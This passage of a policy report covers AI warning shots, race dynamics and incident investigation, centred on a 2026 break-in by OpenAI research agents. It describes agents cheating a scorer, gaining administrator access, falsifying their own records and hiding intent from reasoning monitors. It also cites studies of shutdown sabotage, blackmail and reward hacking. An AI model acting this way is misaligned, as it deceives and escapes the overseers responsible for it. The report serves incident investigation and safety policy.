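Cotra recommends removing the training tasks that reward cheating, instead of penalizing the cheating that monitors catch. She also wants companies to keep their methods of detecting misbehavior separate from the scores they use in training. She regards both ideas as hypotheses that still need testing. The model that OpenAI shut down would be valuable for this work, because researchers could run it in a more secure setting and change the conditions one at a time. At the time of the interview, OpenAI was not letting anyone do so.

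Cotra also thinks it is a mistake to respond to incidents by stopping dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some tests during their 2026 pauses. A company may need to stop briefly while it repairs its test environment. But such tests revealed some of the 2026 incidents, so fewer incidents during a pause may only reflect less testing. Before restarting, a company should look for misbehavior with methods that were not used in training the model.

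## Could a warning shot speed up the race or produce the wrong rules?

A warning shot that everybody notices can still fail to cause a useful slowdown. It may convince rivals to hurry, lead governments to restrict the wrong thing, or persuade too few people to make a difference.

### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a warning shot by itself won't slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. In the paper, the finance researcher David Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy AGI becomes the leader, the other becomes the follower, and the game ends. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

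- V is the value of AGI if it does what its developers intend.
- π is the probability that it does.
- D is the cost to each player if it doesn't and a global disaster follows.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- S is the follower's share of the value.

The two payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A global disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader, so the term (1 − π) × D appears in both lines. A player is indifferent between leading and following when the payoffs are equal. The disaster term then cancels, which leaves:

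V = I / [(1 − 2S) × π]

If AGI is worth more than this, each player would rather lead than follow, however bad the disaster would be. Deployment pays in its own right only above a second threshold, where the leader's payoff becomes positive:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π]

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse possible disaster (a larger D) raises the second threshold but leaves the first unchanged, so the region grows.

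Suppose, for illustration, that V is 60, I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.5 and S is zero. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both want to lead, even though neither would lose anything if neither deployed. If a warning shot then convinces them that a disaster would be twice as bad, the leader's expected loss rises to 80 and the follower's to 100, so leading is still better by 20.

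A warning shot can also speed up the race if each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Each then expects that following would mean living with the risk from a less careful developer's system. This belief adds D × (π for oneself − π for the rival) to the advantage of leading, an addition Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a player that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 45% will deploy once V passes 10, compared with 20 when the chances are equal. If a warning shot doubles D, the threshold of 10 falls to zero. Both players can hold this belief at once. Tan sees signs of it at several AI companies, including xAI, which Elon Musk presented as a correction to his competitors' systems.

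### Testing the model against the pauses of 2026

Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, the size of a possible disaster. But the Hugging Face break-in was mainly news about π, because it showed that training had produced behavior OpenAI did not intend. Unlike D, π does not cancel, so if both players lower their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.15, the threshold for leading rises from 20 to about 67. AGI is worth only 60 in the example, so both would wait.

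The effect of a warning shot also depends on whose models misbehave. A company's safety work looks better by comparison after an incident at a rival, but worse after an incident of its own. This fits what happened in 2026, when the first two leading companies to reveal training pauses were the two whose own models had misbehaved. When Amodei asked every company to act as if the break-in had been its own, he was in effect asking them to have less confidence in themselves, not just in OpenAI.

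The model's other assumptions fit companies less well than governments. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is close to zero. If the follower keeps a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example doubles to 40, and if it keeps 40%, the threshold is 100. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that loses two weeks can still expect a large share of the market. But some officials describe the contest with China as if S were close to zero. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

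Tan also assumes that harm falls equally on everyone, but the break-in embarrassed OpenAI much more than its competitors, and OpenAI had to pay for the investigation and repairs. Harm that only the leader suffers does not cancel out. In the example, if the leader alone loses an extra 40 when its AGI fails, the threshold for leading rises from 20 to 60.

The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that the rival also holds back with probability q, in which case neither loses anything. With S at zero, the threshold becomes:

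V = [I + q × (1 − π) × D] / π

The disaster now affects the decision. In the example, a player will wait if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to wait too. If a warning shot doubles D, that threshold falls to 20%. A frightening incident can therefore make restraint easier between rivals that trust each other a little, but it does nothing if they don't trust each other at all. Tan discusses a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, a research organization, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before a race begins, and that each side now expects the other to speed up.

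The 2026 pauses show that companies sometimes stop alone. OpenAI had already stopped some of its research when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to The Next Web, acknowledged that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. Anthropic paused some of its training after a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had described the company's view that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its broader safety goals.

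These pauses still test the model only weakly, because it is about the final decision to deploy AGI. Tan expects a player to feel less pressure to race while it is sure that its rival is far from deployment, and to sprint when the rival gets close. Pauses of a few weeks fit this pattern, so they give little reason to expect restraint later.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require a deposit that developers would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the ideal deposit is twice D. He admits that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the players could agree to share the gains. In the example, the leader would wait as long as is best for both only if the follower got about 45% of the value.

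### When an incident looks like a rival's strength

A shock can also set off a race by drawing attention to a competitor. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett of the US Navy dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Americans already knew the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August. Sputnik made those facts frightening, because a country that could orbit a satellite might also be able to orbit a larger one carrying nuclear weapons.

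The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up. Within a year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to put federal money into education. By 1959, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was three times what it had been before Sputnik. The launch created an opportunity to change policy, and the people ready to use it wanted more research and faster progress.

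When AI agents break into a company's servers, they show that their developer has lost control of them and that they are good at hacking. A defense official may care more about the hacking ability and conclude that the country needs better agents than its rivals have. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the employees' letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

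The 2026 incidents did not speed up the race the way Sputnik did, partly because American companies' models caused them and there was no foreign achievement to match. The US and Chinese governments even set up a hotline for AI incidents. A similar attack by a Chinese model would be more likely to speed up the race, especially if it showed that China was ahead.

The possibility that a warning shot sets off a sprint lowers the value of preparing for a slowdown. The earlier worked example gave a slowdown a 40% chance after a warning shot. If one warning shot in four instead leads to a sprint, with no chance of a slowdown, that chance falls to 30%. The chance that AI is dangerous and a slowdown also happens falls from 6.75% to 5.25%. This calculation leaves out the harm a sprint would do by shortening the time for safety work.

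### Rules aimed at the wrong problem

Governments can take an incident seriously and still prepare for the wrong danger. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s. German rearmament had alarmed the French, but they prepared for an infantry assault like those of the First World War. In 1940, German motorized forces went around the line through the Ardennes.

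Leicht thinks officials could easily mistake an AI disaster for something more familiar. A cyberattack carried out with AI may look like the work of unusually skilled criminals. Governments would then strengthen firewalls and regulate power companies' security, but do nothing about the AI models. A pandemic's origin can take even longer to establish. He notes that serious discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only years after the outbreak.

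The public may also focus on a minor AI problem. Developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first harm they fail to prevent could be a lesser one that nobody expected. Leicht's example is a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording, that causes a stock market panic. Legislators might respond with rules for online platforms, which would do little about agents that escape from test environments.

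Blaming a single company is another way to misread an incident. OpenAI made mistakes that contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, and requiring it to fix them was reasonable. But METR had found smaller incidents at all the major AI companies. A government that punished only OpenAI would leave the same training methods in use elsewhere, and other companies might learn to keep quiet about their own incidents. Banning one model or design would also leave the problem in place if developers could produce the same behavior with a slightly different one.

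### Stopping sales while training continues

A government might also ban sales of the most capable models but let companies keep training new ones. People who worry about AI disagree about whether this would help.

Critics of such bans think the bans would hide progress without slowing it, because training could continue at full speed. With fewer people using each model, developers would also have less chance to find faults in weaker systems before much stronger ones arrived.

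Defenders reply that sales pay for training. If companies can't sell their best models, investors expect lower returns and put less money into the next ones. The same reasoning supports taxes on AI, liability for the harm it does, and stricter enforcement of copyright on training data. Some defenders want to campaign for these measures now, so that the public knows whom to turn to after an incident.

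Whether a ban speeds up the race probably depends on how long it lasts. A company that is barred from serving customers can immediately use the spare chips for research. If it normally divides its chips equally between customers and research, a sales ban could double its computing power for research until the lost revenue forced it to cut back. The twenty-day US ban on Anthropic's best models in June 2026 was far too short to change investors' plans. A ban that investors expected to last for years would lead them to invest less, but companies could make a lot of progress before the money ran out.

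Sales bans would not have prevented the main incidents of 2026 either. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and the agent that reached the live internet in September was in a training run. To prevent incidents like these, a government has to regulate training and testing too. Sales restrictions could still add financial pressure, but they give alignment researchers little extra time if the next model arrives on schedule.

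### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies that would have to slow down may also influence the rules. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026, first published in The Conversation) describes how the leading companies could benefit from a slowdown. Slowing down voluntarily might put off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A safety pause could also let companies concentrate on earning back what they had spent, and give them an excuse if their models had stopped improving.

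The last suggestion doesn't fit the evidence well, because AI progress sped up in the second half of 2026. The other motives are plausible. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the company heads who signed the employees' letter of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted by The Next Web). OpenAI and Anthropic then briefly paused some of their work.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that agreement among employees of such bitter rivals was striking and that people should take it as a warning. The agreement is some evidence that the concern is sincere, but established companies can compete fiercely and still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. They also don't all want tighter rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values".

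A more useful test is whom each proposal would burden. Embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic itself, since outsiders could see its failures and delay its work. Amodei's proposed limits on chip exports would mostly burden other companies. A rule can reduce risk even if its supporters profit from it, but officials should be more skeptical of one that doesn't affect its supporters' own training.

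### How far would an incident change skeptics' minds?

People who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe may not change their minds much after an incident. The evidence usually cited for this is a 2023 experiment by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The results of this experiment, mentioned earlier, are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

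The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating and making forecasts. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then estimated how that chance would change if particular events happened by 2030. The table gives the median answers for three of these events. The participants forecast the last two events twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. For the evaluators' finding, the table gives only the later forecast.

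| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Skeptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Warning shot | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls (ten minutes) | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls (ten minutes) | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
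| Two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls (one hour) | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls (one hour) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown (one hour) | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown (one hour) | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |

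On the question about a warning shot, the skeptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.25%. For the two escalating disasters, it rose to 0.32% in the quick forecast and to 1.3% when they took longer. People who retell the study sometimes wrongly attribute the 0.25% figure to the escalating disasters.

The skeptics' increase from 0.10% to 0.25% is tiny in absolute terms, but the new estimate is 2.5 times the old one. The concerned group's estimate rose by less than half. If we treat the median answers as one person's, the skeptics thought a warning shot was about 2.4 times as likely in worlds headed for catastrophe as in the average world, close to the 2.3 used in this report's earlier worked example. So the skeptics accepted that incidents are evidence of danger, but they started from a very low estimate.

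A small change in the estimate also doesn't mean that someone would oppose a slowdown. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Participants could also consider society's response to an incident, which may explain why the concerned group's estimate fell to 17% in the longer forecast about escalating disasters. Individual answers in that group ranged from 6% to 90%. Neither group expected governments to respond strongly. The median skeptic thought there was a 3% chance that countries would enforce an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and the median concerned participant thought there was a 5% chance.

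The study is weak evidence about how people actually react to incidents, because it had few participants and people may not know what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet several of these participants lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had begun to give AI more attention.

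The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts in an earlier tournament of 169 people. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, so the results don't show which group to trust.

### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

Leicht thinks AI policy groups rely too much on a future shock to make their proposals popular, because a suitable shock may never come. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first people to get past them could be a determined group that does enormous harm. Job losses may be too gradual to make headlines in any one month. He also argues that near misses rarely attract much public attention, although the Hugging Face break-in did, despite causing little direct damage.

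He expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians will respond by taking positions they are slow to abandon. If that shock concerns a minor problem, the sides will already have formed when a more relevant one comes. But the disaster research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that policy windows tend to open after several similar events. Both could be true if repeated incidents open the window but politicians then adopt the proposals they settled on after the first.

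Leicht suggests that policy groups get better at quickly identifying AI's part in a disaster, since public attention peaks when the harm happens, not when investigators finish their report. Leicht also suggests that they form alliances with groups that an unexpected incident could make influential, such as unions and AI ethicists.

Some campaigners for a pause go further and compare hoping for warning shots to waiting for the cavalry. They find it callous to hope for a disaster, and they doubt that people will understand one without preparation. In one imagined case, an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or accepted a different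 explanation. The campaigners conclude that a movement will gain from a warning shot only to the extent that it has already persuaded people.

Others reply that people can prepare for policy windows without hoping for disasters. They agree that most of the persuading has to happen before a window opens, but think a group's plans should still depend on whether it expects political change to come steadily or in bursts. If it expects steady change, it should use its money and staff now, but if it expects bursts, it has reason to keep some in reserve.

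Another reply is that incidents are useful even if they don't change public opinion. Aviation investigators study crashes because engineers can't foresee every failure, and AI researchers could learn from incidents in the same way. Some people who make this comparison oppose a pause because they think researchers can't make AI safe without experience of real failures. But the comparison holds only if the failures are small enough to survive and investigators can explain them before developers deploy much more capable systems.

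## What has to be found out after an incident?

An incident shows that something has gone wrong, but finding out why can take much longer. If AI agents break into a company's servers during a test, the cause could be a badly designed test, a habit they learned in training, or a goal they would pursue anywhere, and each of these needs a different fix.

A full diagnosis has six steps. Investigators preserve the model and its records, reconstruct what happened, infer the model's motive, reproduce the behavior under controlled conditions, test whether other models share it, and check that a proposed remedy removes the cause. The most detailed public example is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their report on August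 26, 2026. They learned a lot about what the agents did and why, but they could not rerun the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about wider patterns and remedies.

### Preserving the model and the records

Most of the evidence in an AI incident is data, and a company can destroy it while fixing the problem. On July 4, heavy traffic from AI agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal software systems. OpenAI investigated, and on July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6, so they had little evidence of how the agents' cooperation began.

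Agents can also tamper with the evidence. By July 19, the agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held their main message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure.

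The model is evidence too. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model that OpenAI later shut down. OpenAI encrypted the model, which at least preserves it, but did not let researchers run it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains why investigators need private records as well as public ones. In one example, testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information. An investigator who hadn't seen the email might think the agent had misbehaved on its own. Existing reporting systems rely mainly on public data, which leaves out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working.

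### Reconstructing what happened

Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They also needed to know how much was missing, so they picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At first they could trace only 3 of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to the agents that wrote them. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in that set. The larger set also showed that agents had succeeded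 in falsifying some of their own records, which the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after the second visit.

Three people couldn't read all these transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

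The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

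Future investigators could have a model from another developer repeat the analysis. They could also plant known cases of misconduct in the transcripts and count how many the AI analysts find. If the analysts find only half, investigators should assume the analysts are missing real cases too.

### Inferring the motive

The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Part of their evidence was the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI analyst read this reasoning and found that 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The analyst classified information about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

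The evidence suggests that most of the agents were trying to get a passing score and had no long-term plan to gain power. The test gave them a strong reason to cheat, since its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted method.

If agents cheat to get a score, developers can remove impossible tasks, let agents report that a task can't be done, and stop rewarding cheating during training. If a model has a long-term aim, these changes would not remove it, and the model could hide it during the revised tests. The developer would have to find the aim and retrain or replace the model.

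Better security alone is not enough in either case. Cotra told Axios that relying on it was a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for weaknesses.

However, score-seeking doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help the group. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. But the investigators' agreement did not cover how training had produced the behavior.

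Written reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, offers a way to check it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested such methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model organism (a model deliberately given a fault for researchers to study) whose hidden aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the aim.

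Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, tests of the model's behavior and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The Hugging Face investigators could not even question the main model, but they had its written reasoning.

### Reproducing the behavior

An explanation drawn from transcripts is still a hypothesis, which researchers can test by rerunning the model and changing one condition at a time. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In their tests, the resistance disappeared, which suggested that unclear instructions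 had caused it. Palisade later found that some models still resisted under other explicit instructions, so the explanation did not cover every case.

Researchers could apply the same approach to the Hugging Face break-in. The table lists three possible experiments, all in a secure copy of the original test.

| Change to the test | Expected result if agents want a score | Expected result if they have a lasting aim |
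|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable | Far fewer attacks | Some agents still seek access they don't need |
| Let agents report an impossible task without penalty | Most report it and stop | Some report it and keep seeking access |
| Give full marks at the start | Little reason to attack | Attacks continue if access serves the aim |

The results could still mislead, because a model that recognizes that it is being tested might behave well under all three conditions. Researchers would need to make the setting realistic and check the model's internal activity as well as its actions.

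If the original model isn't available, researchers can train a model organism, which is a model deliberately exposed to the suspected cause. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar experiment. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned rewards. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

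This makes the finding about motive less reassuring. An agent that now cheats only to get a higher score may become more broadly misaligned if its developer keeps rewarding the cheating. But a model organism shows only that a cause can produce a behavior, not that it did so in a particular incident.

### Testing whether other models share the behavior

A fault in only one model may call for a repair by one company, but a wider slowdown is easier to justify if many developers' models share the fault. To check whether other models share it, investigators can look for the fault in old records or put different models in the same situation.

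Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The incidents spanned six runs. Their cause differed at least partly from that of the Hugging Face break-in, because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

The false instructions don't fully explain the incidents, because one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its task after recognizing that it had probably reached a real system. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the incidents independently.

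Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If another company's model misbehaved at the same rate, investigators would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. With 1,000 runs, the chance would be about 4%. The true rate would depend on the test environment, but a small number of clean runs is weak evidence that a rare behavior is absent.

Researchers can learn more from each run by choosing situations likely to provoke the fault. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) tested 16 leading models in the same fictional office scenarios, in which a model might face replacement or a conflict with its assigned goal. Models from every developer tested sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Because the scenarios were artificial, the results show what models can do under pressure but not how often they do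 it in normal use.

The pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could make it easier to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) also rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permission and one for what it did to avoid detection. If investigators used the same scales for every company, they could more easily see whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern.

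### Checking that a remedy works

A remedy can reduce the number of problems reported without reducing the number that occur. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the company sees cheating on 8% of tasks. After retraining, the company sees it on only 2%. The model may now cheat on 2.5% of tasks, with the monitor as effective as before, or it may still cheat on 10%, with the monitor catching only 20% of the cheating. The company couldn't tell from its alerts alone which had happened.

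*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to repair their model organism. After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but it was much less likely to develop the broader misbehavior.

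Companies should therefore test a remedy in situations that differ from those used in training. They also need detection methods that played no part in the training, as Cotra has recommended. Model organisms are useful for these tests because researchers already know what the fault is. If a remedy only hides the fault in a model organism, companies shouldn't rely on it for a model whose faults they don't know.

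### How independent was the Hugging Face investigation?

Critics of the investigation think OpenAI had too much control over it for it to be independent. OpenAI chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from the last week. This excluded the following days, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, which fits Hugging Face's account. That is a reasonable end date for a study of the attack, but a study of what went wrong at OpenAI needed to include the later days.

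The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out three topics from METR's July list of what such an investigation should cover: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior and could correct it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI could safely restart its research would have needed answers on the omitted topics.

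OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the investigators' report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also wrote that they took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings of its own report.

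The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be careful in criticizing it.

To its credit, OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first sets of data proved inadequate. It answered questions and supplied unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. This makes the findings about the agents' behavior that week fairly convincing. But the investigators got the better data because OpenAI chose to provide it, and another company could refuse.

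### What a standing investigation body would need

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, can investigate air accidents without an airline's permission and demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board writes its own conclusions. The commentators Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents, which could work with outside experts such as METR. They acknowledge that the Hugging Face break-in was less severe than a plane crash, but they expect more such attacks, including worse ones.

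| What investigators need | US air accidents | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | The board can compel evidence and testimony | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| A duty to report | Operators must notify the board of accidents | No policy on frontier AI required a report |
| Preserved evidence | Operators must keep wreckage and records | OpenAI decided what to keep |
| Control over scope | The board decides what to examine | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions |
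| Editorial independence | The board publishes its own findings | OpenAI could remove nonpublic information |

An AI investigation body would face some problems that air-accident investigators don't. A copy of a frontier model is valuable and possibly dangerous, so the body would have to examine it at the developer's offices or in a very secure facility. It would also need enough computing power to rerun experiments, and AI analysts that weren't all built by the company under investigation.

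An AI investigation body would also have to work quickly. Major air-accident investigations often take a year or more. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a final report after that long might describe models that companies had already replaced. The body could publish early findings within weeks and continue the slower experiments afterward. Embedded evaluators, who already know a company's systems, could help it start sooner.

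### Making companies report incidents

Investigators can't examine an incident they don't know about. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub for voluntary reporting of AI incidents, probably under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A voluntary system is easier to set up, but the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the strongest reason not to report them.

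Companies may also worry about lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting could expose companies to litigation, and preferred a system limited to critical incidents. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Aviation law offers a partial solution by barring lawyers from using the safety board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use much of the underlying factual evidence.

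The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report incidents, according to Politico (2026). The published draft gives them 15 days to report and requires them to preserve model weights and activity records, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

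The draft bill generally covers only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so it might not qualify for a shutdown order under the bill it helped to inspire. Whitford (2026) made a similar point in August in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, noting that lawmakers had no clear way to handle serious testing and training incidents that posed no imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could close the gap by covering any incident that affects systems outside the test, wherever it began.

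Congress can also investigate incidents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due by October 1, and said a Senate subcommittee planned an investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A congressional committee can demand testimony, but it doesn't normally have the staff or equipment to rerun a frontier model. Committees also choose their subjects for political reasons, so they might not investigate the next incident.

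### Deciding how serious an incident is

Companies and governments have to act before investigators finish. A year before the break-in, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how ready they were. The RAND researchers defined loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring.

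Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write escalation rules stating who must act and when, and practice using them. They wanted governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. They also warned that ordinary cybersecurity might not contain an AI system that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

OpenAI paused some tests after the July 4 outage, repaired the flaw it had found, and approved a restart on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. An escalation rule that kept the tests paused until someone had both repaired the flaw and explained the agents' behavior might have prevented the attack.

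*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual changes in a model's behavior. It also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people's means of control have fundamentally failed.

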